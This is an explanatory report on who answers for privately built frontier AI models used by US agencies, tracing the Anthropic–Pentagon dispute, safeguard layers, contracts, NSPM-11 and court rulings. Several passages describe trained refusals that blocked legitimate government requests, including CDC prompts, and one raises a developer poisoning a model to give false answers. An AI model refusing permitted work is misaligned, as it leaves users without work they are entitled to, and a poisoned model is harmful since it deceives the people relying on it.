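# Who is responsible for safety when governments use privately built frontier AI models

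## How a private company's AI model ends up inside a government system

American soldiers, intelligence analysts and civil servants now do part of their work with privately built frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train these models, called developers, include Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Other firms often come between the developer and the official who uses the model. They run the model on their computers or adapt it to a particular job, and the agency adds its own rules and checks. When the model gets something badly wrong, several of these parties might have been able to prevent it, and it is often unclear which of them is responsible.

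The Department of Defense, commonly called the Pentagon, has left the fullest public record. Since September 2025 it has also used the name Department of War.

### From developer to agency

More is publicly known about how Claude entered government systems than about any other model, because its developer, Anthropic, and the Pentagon went to court. They had disagreed about two uses that Anthropic's terms forbade, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon excluded the company in early 2026. The lawsuit made many engineering details public, many of them among the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

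Anthropic trained the model, Claude. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was the host, running the model on its computers. The data-analysis contractor Palantir was the integrator, the firm that adapts a model to a government task by adding data, instructions and tools. Defense and intelligence agencies were the users. Palantir announced this arrangement in November 2024 and described itself as the first industry partner to bring Claude into classified environments. The roles overlapped a little because the model was in Palantir's own secret-level environment, which ran with AWS's support.

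By May 2026, Claude was in use on classified networks inside Palantir's Maven toolkit, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) describes the Maven Smart System as the Pentagon's flagship AI software for command and control, battlefield awareness and combining intelligence. Anthropic said national security agencies used Claude for work including intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

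Anthropic has the most control over the model before delivery and almost none afterwards. On Pentagon systems, its part ends when it hands the model to the department or to a prime contractor, the firm that holds the main contract. The district court found that from then on Anthropic cannot open, alter or shut down the model, or read the prompts. The installed model does not change on its own. To improve it, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the customer has to replace the old one with it. In April the company had told a federal appeals court that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Pentagon officials had argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but by August the government had backed away from that argument.

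The host controls the machines, so in practice it can keep the model running or take it down. The integrator sets up everything around the model, including the databases it can draw on, the standing instructions that come ahead of the user's question, and the tools it can operate. Tools matter a great deal because they can let a model act as an agent, carrying out tasks with little or no human supervision, which raises the risk of a bad outcome. The agency picks the task, writes the prompts and decides what to do with the answer.

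*Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a different arrangement for OpenAI's classified work. OpenAI says it will supply its models only through the cloud and will itself run the "safety stack", the safeguards around a deployed model. These include classifiers, programs that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable, which OpenAI says it can update while the model is in use. Engineers with security clearances are to work alongside the government. If the arrangement operates as described, OpenAI keeps some control over the model after delivery, which Anthropic did not. But this is OpenAI's own account, and it quotes only some of the contract's clauses. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) was still asking the Pentagon for the full terms, and asking whether OpenAI's had changed between February and May.

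### Where safety can be secured

In this field, "safeguards" are measures that limit what a model will do. People can also catch failures at other points.

| Layer | What happens there | Who normally runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer works on alignment: how far the model pursues what its developers and users intend, including when no one is checking | Developer |
| Refusals | The model declines certain requests | Developer, sometimes at a customer's request |
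| Filters | Separate software blocks a prompt or an answer while the model is running | Developer or host |
| Monitoring | Someone keeps records of use and looks through them for misuse or error | Developer, host or agency |
| Human review | A person checks the output before acting on it | Agency |
| Testing | Evaluators give the model structured tests of what it can do and how it behaves | Developer and public testers before release; host and agency before installation |

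The government version of a model may lack some of the safeguards that the public version has. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, which Anthropic has supplied to national security users since March 2025, has only a limited monitor. According to the district court, the monitor records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The remaining safeguard is the usage policy, the developer's written rules on what customers may use a model for. The Pentagon's version of Anthropic's policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited the two disputed uses, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the policy and could not directly see what the Pentagon was doing.

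Models can also refuse requests they should answer. In 2025, the commercial model refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Military customers have asked for fewer refusals from the start. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". So the buyer may partly shape this layer, even though the developer builds it.

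The agency is responsible for human review, and some parts of the military took this seriously early. In 2024 the Marine Corps told its people to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*. Such a rule depends on users having the time and knowledge to check the outputs.

There are two kinds of testing. Pre-deployment testing measures what a model can do and how it behaves in general before its public release. Developers do most of it, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, tests some models under voluntary agreements. Suitability testing checks whether a model is fit for one agency's use. For Claude, cloud providers and the Pentagon ran security tests and evaluations of each new version before approving it. They gave it prompts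 that imitated real work and compared its behavior with baselines and with human responses. The district court found that Anthropic did not run or supervise these evaluations and only responded to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Arguments about who is responsible for a model often go wrong because people mean different things by "responsible." One person may mean technical control, the power to change or stop the model. Another may mean a contractual duty, something a party has promised to do or not to do. A lawyer may mean liability, which determines who pays or faces a penalty after harm. In government, the word very often means accountability, an official's obligation to explain a decision to superiors, Congress and the public.

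Suppose an intelligence agency uses Claude on a contractor's platform to summarize field reports. The model attributes an attack to the wrong man, and an officer orders his arrest based on the summary. Anthropic trained the model but cannot access the installed copy, which the agency and its contractors can switch off. The contractor has promised the agency a working system, but Anthropic may have promised the agency nothing directly, because its agreement may be with the contractor. (In the real dispute, a Pentagon memorandum referred to Anthropic's terms of service as part of a contract with the department's prime contractor.) If the man sues, a court may find no one liable. The officer still has to account for the arrest to a commander, regardless of the contracts.

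Accountability in this last sense requires at least knowing who is in charge. Vincent reported that in November 2026 Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was directing the Maven program. The office in charge of Maven had just become the Super Intelligence Office, after the president ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Its redesigned website listed only its two top officials. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, said that who runs a program like Maven "isn't a minor detail".

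### The main routes into government

The large military agreements began in mid-2025. OpenAI won the first in June, to develop prototypes for office work and warfighting. It was worth up to $200 million, but the Pentagon committed just under $2 million at signing, according to Breaking Defense, with completion expected in July 2026. OpenAI said at the time that every use had to follow its usage policies, which forbade weapons development. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced all four awards, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling. According to the announcement, many staff already had access to models through other software, including Maven and an Army workspace run by Ask Sage. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) covers records of the military's dealings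 with all four developers, which came out in September 2026 after a lawsuit by the news site The Intercept.

Most military users access these models through GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for the portal in February, but it arrived only on August 31, after what Tucker (2026) described in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* as months of security testing. Grok joined the same day. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest rating for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). An Impact Level covers how safely a cloud service stores and processes data, not whether a model's answers are right.

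The Pentagon next turned to classified networks, announcing agreements on May 1, 2026 with AWS, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. The list includes both companies that develop models and companies that host them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, spoke of open-source suppliers, makers of proprietary models and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and AWS. Breaking Defense reported that some of the eight were still finalizing their contracts. The Pentagon gave no prices and didn't say when the models would be available. Reflection still hadn't released a model publicly when Warren wrote to the Pentagon two months later.

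Civilian agencies can buy AI models through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. In August 2025, GSA and Anthropic announced a deal to supply Claude to the executive branch, Congress and the courts. The extent of Claude's use became visible only after February 27, 2026, when President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and GSA suspended Claude on USAi, its AI service for agencies. Within about a week, the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Veterans Affairs had moved to cut off or suspend access, according to records before the district court.

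Anthropic's position has since changed. The district court ruled in August that the government's campaign against the company was unlawful, though it accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts, as Reuters reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified work off Claude by October, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The best-documented supply chain may therefore no longer be in use at the Pentagon, although other developers' models can reach an agency in much the same way.

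Use of generative AI in the department has grown very fast. Roughly 80,000 people there were using it when the second Trump administration took office, a Pentagon official told the conference covered in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). The official said that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them nearly every day. That total may have been out of date, since *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gave almost the same number at the start of July. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published the same week in September, gave a higher figure. Maven has only a little over 100,000 users, but they plan and run military operations, while much of the traffic on GenAI.mil is paperwork.

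### Three views of who should answer

Pentagon leaders argue that the government alone should answer for how it uses a model, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto over military decisions. Anthropic argues that a developer must keep part of the responsibility because it knows best where its model is unreliable. OpenAI's insistence on running its own safeguards suggests a similar view. Critics such as Warren trust neither side to settle the matter in private, and those who share that distrust want Congress or an independent tester to set the terms. These groups disagree partly on principle, above all on whether a private company may limit what an elected government does. Much of the remaining disagreement depends on facts: what the contracts assign to each party, what government testers examine and leave out, whether agencies ask for evidence of alignment when they buy, who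 can monitor or stop a model once it is installed, and who pays when it causes harm.

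## The view that the government alone should answer

Pentagon leaders want every AI supplier to let the government use its models for anything the law permits, whatever the developer's usage policy says. The contract term for this is "any lawful use". Its defenders want the limits on military AI to come from the law and from officials who can lose their posts over a bad decision, and they see no reason for a software company to add its own.

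### How the demand arose

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, took over the department's AI work in August 2025 and read the contracts he had inherited. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that Anthropic's contained "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", including planning strikes. Three months of negotiation followed, and he says much of it was about hypothetical cases. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base at night, too many for people to fight off, and an AI system could shoot them down with a laser. In another, incoming hypersonic missiles leave 90 seconds to respond. Michael says Anthropic kept offering exceptions, but he decided they would never be enough because nobody could list in advance everything a department of three million people might need.

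Anthropic disputes parts of this story and called the claim that it had told Michael to phone whenever he needed another exception "patently false". Michael's practical point doesn't depend on that claim, since any list of banned uses will catch some that nobody meant to ban. But his point is weaker against Anthropic's final position, which had narrowed to the two prohibitions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms (SecurityWeek, *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*).

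Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made the demand official policy on January 9 in an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026). He told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave acquisition officials 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

Most of the strategy is about speed. Hegseth wants users to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement that does not come from statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

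Hegseth also redefined "responsible AI", a phrase that usually refers to practices such as testing and human oversight. In a speech on January 12, quoted in Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), he said it meant truthful AI used securely and within the laws that govern the department. Under that definition, a developer's extra rules are a fault in the product and don't make the model more responsible.

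### The argument, step by step

The argument begins with who has to answer for the use of force. Soldiers answer to commanders, commanders to civilian leaders, and the president to voters. In June 2026 President Trump put this idea at the center of *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in national security. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the directive describes a chain of command that runs from the public through the elected president to the troops. An AI company has no place in that chain. Voters can't remove its chief executive, and no superior officer can discipline its engineers.

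Hegseth put this view bluntly on February 27, when he announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In the statement, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, he accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Jeremy Lewin, a State Department under secretary, argued the case more carefully in posts on X, which the user quantumwannabe copied to Hacker News. He said that two contracts could contain much the same limits but differ in who interprets them. In his view, public institutions decide what the limits mean if they refer to statutes and official policies, but a "single unaccountable CEO" decides if they are a company's own rules.

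People who hold this view object more to who sets the limits than to what the limits are. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, sides with the Pentagon and has warned of a "corporatocracy" (Fortune, 2026). But he also thought a more tactful negotiator could probably have won terms equivalent to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026).

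Another argument for this view is that a supplier's veto could endanger troops in the middle of an operation. After US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude. Anthropic calls the inquiry routine, but *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to their access. Michael imagined that a refusal or an outage during the next operation could leave troops exposed. In that case, the company would have shared in the decision, but only the commander would have taken the blame.

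The evidence supports only part of this fear. Nobody at Anthropic could have shut off an installed copy of Claude, because the company cannot reach it. But a refusal that Anthropic had trained into the model could still block a request at a bad moment, without anyone deciding that it should. Michael also worried that a rogue developer might "poison the model", for instance by training it to give false answers. Both risks arise before delivery. His remedy is several suppliers on identical terms, so that the department can replace any one of them.

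Finally, Michael argues that existing law already sets the necessary limits. He told reporters in February that surveillance laws had gone through the democratic process and that the department had had rules on autonomy for years. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) reports that he called it "not democratic" for one company to add policies beyond what Congress had passed. He also said "We want guardrails", as long as they suit military work. So he accepts safeguards against misuse, but not a developer's definition of misuse that blocks lawful operations.

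### What NSPM-11 adds

Section 2(d) of the memorandum, headed "Accountability", bars national security agencies from using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and requires every use to respect civil liberties and privacy law. Commanders, directors and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting these obligations at every level of command.

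The paragraph covers less than the heading suggests, because its obligations concern speech, bias, surveillance, civil liberties and privacy. It does not make any particular official answer for a model that misreads a photograph or invents a source. Section 2(c) covers reliability and places that duty on the "national security enterprise" as a whole, meaning the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a security role. A commander would still answer for such an error under ordinary military rules.

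Enforcement is also weak. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) points out that section 2(d) has no oversight body or reporting requirement of its own, which leaves enforcement to the commanders and agency heads themselves. The memorandum also creates no rights enforceable in court, so someone subjected to unlawful surveillance would have to rely on other laws.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, nevertheless sees more continuity than change here. In his half of Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he writes that experts from both parties have argued for years that humans must remain accountable for military AI. The Biden memorandum that NSPM-11 replaced took the same position.

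Section 3(b), which covers suppliers, has more force. Trump orders the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and the heads of other agencies with national security systems to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that "have repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policies in section 2. The order also covers subcontractors, which matters because agencies often get a developer's model through a contractor such as Palantir. Agencies may end a contract for default, meaning that the supplier failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault.

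An agency can keep a company it needs, but only under a waiver that lasts at most a year. The agency head must report each waiver in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads section 3(b) as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That is very likely the purpose, given the fight with Anthropic and the memorandum's separate ban on vendors being able to block or disable a system, but the wording is looser. Section 2 is mostly instructions to agencies, so each agency has to decide what it means for a company to act against those instructions. An agency might decide that a supplier did so because its models kept failing or because it kept asking for a clause on surveillance.

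### Critics who share the premise

Some people who distrust the Pentagon's use of AI agree that a company shouldn't be making these decisions. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Biddle that private corporations were gaining power over matters that are "ultimately state obligations", including targeting recommendations and the guardrails on a state's military use of AI. But she was just as worried about the Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates", which she took to mean a model with few safeguards or none. (OpenAI and the Pentagon say the wording came from a draft and is not in the final contract.) Khlaaf thinks the state should take more care because it must answer for its wars.

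David Gantt, a Harvard law student, goes further in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (2026). He agrees with both of Anthropic's prohibitions and calls the supply chain designation a brazen abuse of power, but he thinks the prohibitions were not Anthropic's to impose. A new board could quietly drop them, and the public would have no recourse. If the Pentagon had agreed to the limits, he adds, they would have taken effect without a hearing or a vote, and Congress would have felt less pressure to pass a law.

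The companies accept much of this view. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions" (Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). Anthropic has said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it never objected to a particular operation. The main dispute is whether a company may set conditions before it sells. Firms in other industries routinely do this, and a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere.

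The policy writer Dean Ball, whom thezvi quotes, objects to the word "democratic" in the Pentagon's argument. He writes that control by the people is not the same as control by the government. Defenders of the Pentagon can answer that the government is at least the one party to the contract that voters can replace.

### Lawful but unreliable

An "any lawful use" clause determines what the government may ask a model to do, but not how well the model does it. A model can pick out the wrong building even when the strike is legal. Anthropic raised this problem about fully autonomous weapons, for which it said today's leading systems "are simply not reliable enough".

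Michael's answer is to allow more autonomy where the risk is low. He said on the podcast covered by SecurityWeek that the military was developing procedures for this, and gave the example of Golden Dome, a planned missile defense system based partly in space. An automatic shot at a missile in space puts few bystanders in danger, and a human operator might not be able to make out the target in the 90 seconds available. A supplier's blanket ban would rule out this use along with far more dangerous ones. In his view, the department should find out for itself which tasks a model can handle, and NSPM-11 calls for standard testing methods.

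That is a good reply if the testing gets done. But Hegseth's strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and the new board can waive any testing rule that Congress hasn't written into law. The defense then depends on Hegseth's judgment that delay is the greater danger. He may be right about some systems, since troops without a working drone defense are also at risk. The strategy, however, applies that judgment to every kind of AI and contains no estimate of either risk.

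### Commanders who cannot judge the model

Officers may have to answer for a tool they cannot assess. Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), describes the government as a customer for technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". An officer might order an arrest because Claude's summary names the wrong man. The summary reads well, and the officer may have no way of knowing that this version of the model tends to confuse similar names. Disciplining the officer afterwards would do little to help the man who was wrongly arrested.

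Defenders can reply that commanders have always answered for aircraft and munitions they could not have designed, relying on institutions that test the equipment and on training that covers its faults. Trump ordered something similar for AI in NSPM-11. He gave the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days to set up a curriculum on what current AI can and cannot do, and required systems whose operation people can monitor and correct. Nguyen thinks this approach can work, provided the government builds the means to check what it buys.

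The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because an aircraft type stays in service for decades, long enough for pilots to learn its quirks and teach them to others. Under the January strategy, a new AI model should arrive within 30 days of each public release, and what an officer learned about the old one may no longer apply.

### When the law is silent

The argument from existing law is weakest where Congress has never considered the question. Agencies may lawfully buy personal data from brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, says in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that no law stops an agency from having AI analyze that data, even if the result amounts to mass surveillance.

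*All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten, identifies one main exception, for certain kinds of cellphone location data. According to the post, people's main protection in the past was that nobody could pay enough analysts to read a whole country's messages. A model could read them and give every citizen a loyalty score. Section 2(d) of NSPM-11 wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because it bans only unauthorized or unlawful surveillance.

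In reply, Michael told Pirate Wires that domestic surveillance is "not our business", and that it was odd to hear the complaint from AI companies, which buy databases and scrape the internet themselves. He has also said it would be unlawful for the department to spy on Americans' communications, even through commercial data, which is hard to reconcile with Jain's reading of the law. His better reply is the democratic argument that Congress should fill any gap in the law, and Gantt agrees. But until Congress acts, "any lawful use" lets the department treat the lack of a law as permission, which no voter or legislator chose.

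Even where a law exists, somebody has to decide what it allows. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, points out that when a model is used, the government is the first and often the only interpreter. A contractor who disagrees can dispute the government's reading, but that may take months or years. Lewin's posts suggest the defenders' answer, which is that someone must interpret the rules first, and that courts, Congress and elections can correct a government lawyer's reading but not a chief executive's.

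The US government's mass collection of phone and internet records offers evidence for both sides. Government lawyers under President George W. Bush approved collecting the records without warrants. Justice Department officials threatened to resign, the program later moved under court supervision, and Congress ended it with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. The public checks worked, but the collection had gone on for more than a decade.

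Horowitz thinks a system of human accountability "only works if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances", and he doubts that many people trust the current White House to do so. A defender of the Pentagon's view can share that doubt. Distrust of one administration is a better reason to vote it out or pass stricter laws than to give AI companies a lasting say over what the military may do.

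## The view that the developer must keep part of the responsibility

Anthropic has made the fullest public case that a developer should keep some responsibility for what its models do when governments use them. It argues that the people who train a model know best where it fails, and that they shouldn't supply it for work it can't yet do reliably. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the argument in February 2026, the day before a Pentagon deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He refused to support the use of Anthropic's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

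### What a developer knows

A developer tests many versions of a model before release and sees failures that customers, who get only the finished version, never see. That version may sound as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. In January, Amodei emailed the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals came from understanding "how these particular models behave", including the unusual cases in which they fail. He said the company was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the email in its August ruling.

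The Pentagon also learns about the model from its own tests and from daily use that Anthropic can't see. After a year of classified use, it may well know more than Anthropic about how Claude handles intercepted messages or satellite photographs.

If Anthropic knows about a defect, its obvious duty is to tell the buyer, who can then decide whether to accept the risk. Amodei went further and said the company "will not knowingly provide a product" that endangers American troops and civilians. A duty to warn doesn't by itself justify refusing to sell, but the risk to civilians supports his position, because a general who has been warned can accept a risk on behalf of the army, while the people living near the target have had no warning and no choice. A supplier who expects the system to hit some of them by mistake has a reason to refuse the sale even when the buyer is fully informed.

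### Reliability and rights

Anthropic defends its limit on weapons mainly by arguing that today's models are not reliable enough to use in fully autonomous ones. Amodei called the partly autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine vital, and said that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable and that the Pentagon had not accepted. He also said that, without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons could not exercise the judgment that trained troops show every day.

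Tests could in principle settle most of this, because a good enough model would remove at least the part of the objection that concerns errors. But Amodei's statement contains no test results and no standard that a model would have to meet. A reader can't tell whether Claude picks the wrong target one time in ten or one time in ten thousand, or what error rate Anthropic would accept.

His case against mass surveillance is mostly about rights. He objects to agencies using AI to analyze personal data they can lawfully buy, a practice he thinks is legal only because the law has not caught up. More accurate models would make this problem worse, so progress in AI strengthens Anthropic's case for the surveillance limit while weakening its case for the weapons limit.

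The two arguments overlap a little, because Amodei also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", which is a worry about reliability. But Anthropic's expertise counts for much less on the main surveillance question. Its engineers have no special authority on how much privacy Americans should have, as they do on how often a model misreads an image, although Congress would want to hear from them about what the technology makes possible.

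Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, DW reported. If that is right, the two limits on these uses would have restricted the Pentagon very little, but it still refused to let a supplier write them into the contract.

### From the 2025 agreement to the break

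For about two years, the limits caused no trouble. During that time, the Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the company won its Pentagon agreement. The district court found no sign that anyone in the department saw the limits as a security risk at the time.

The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from early December until March 4. Their emails stayed polite, but by January newspapers were covering the dispute. Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow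 you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable", and said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the restrictions. That act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Amodei replied publicly that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. He refused the terms and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

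On February 27, just over an hour after Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, including those unrelated to defense. He also said Anthropic would continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

Michael wrote the justification afterwards, finishing a four-page memorandum on March 2. Anthropic received formal notice on March 4. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said "I think we are very close here."

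More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full measures could cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026.

### Two designations, two courts

Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, that Hegseth had designated the company twice, under different laws. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of a 2018 law on the security of government technology purchases. Congress sends challenges under the 2018 law straight to the D.C. Circuit, so on March 9 Anthropic sued both there and in the district court in California.

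The early rulings differed. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in California blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation while the case went on. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). Michael called the decision "a disgrace". On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a conflict (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

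The final rulings also reached opposite results. Lin ruled on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the 2-1 majority.

| Issue | District court (§ 3252) | D.C. Circuit (§ 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and speech was not the reason |
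| Statutory authority | Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk, and Hegseth had no power to order contractors to boycott it | The law covered the risk, and the Pentagon had ample support for its finding |
| Procedure | Anthropic had a right to be heard first, and Hegseth skipped required steps | Anthropic got prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |
| Result | Anthropic won most of its claims, including those against the government-wide ban | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it |

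Some of the difference comes from the statutes. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while § 4713 requires only that "any person" may do so or may "otherwise manipulate" the product to disrupt its use. A domestic company with no hostile intent fits the second definition more easily.

The judges also disagreed about what had happened. Katsas relied on trained restrictions that had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed its use in an overseas operation. Lin had found both kinds of evidence weak. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved only the commercial model. An unnamed executive had asked a question about the operation, but nobody had tried to stop it, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation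 that the company had no objection.

Lin has the stronger argument about motive. Michael wrote in his own memorandum that the risk grew because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin's ruling also describes later talks between the government and Anthropic about Mythos, a newer model, which would be odd if officials feared sabotage.

Katsas has a stronger point about the product, because a trained refusal can stop a task whatever the company's motives. But this is true of other frontier models too, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic cites the same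 unpredictability as the reason for its weapons limit. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct can now make a company a supply chain risk, and that other contractors will find it harder to know whether they qualify as one.

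Neither case is necessarily over. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. They had not answered by November 20. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that they would probably agree, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's August ruling. The government had already appealed her March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

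The two courts decided how far the government may go against a supplier that refuses its terms. They did not decide whether Claude can safely choose targets, or who would be responsible if it chose badly. They also did not have to decide whether the Pentagon must accept a supplier's limits, because nobody argued that it must. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free" to choose its AI vendor, and Amodei had called that choice its "prerogative". A court would probably not rule on safety anyway. A Just Security article argues that judges would have had strong reasons to defer if the Pentagon had simply concluded that Claude was unfit for sensitive military work.

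### OpenAI's alternative

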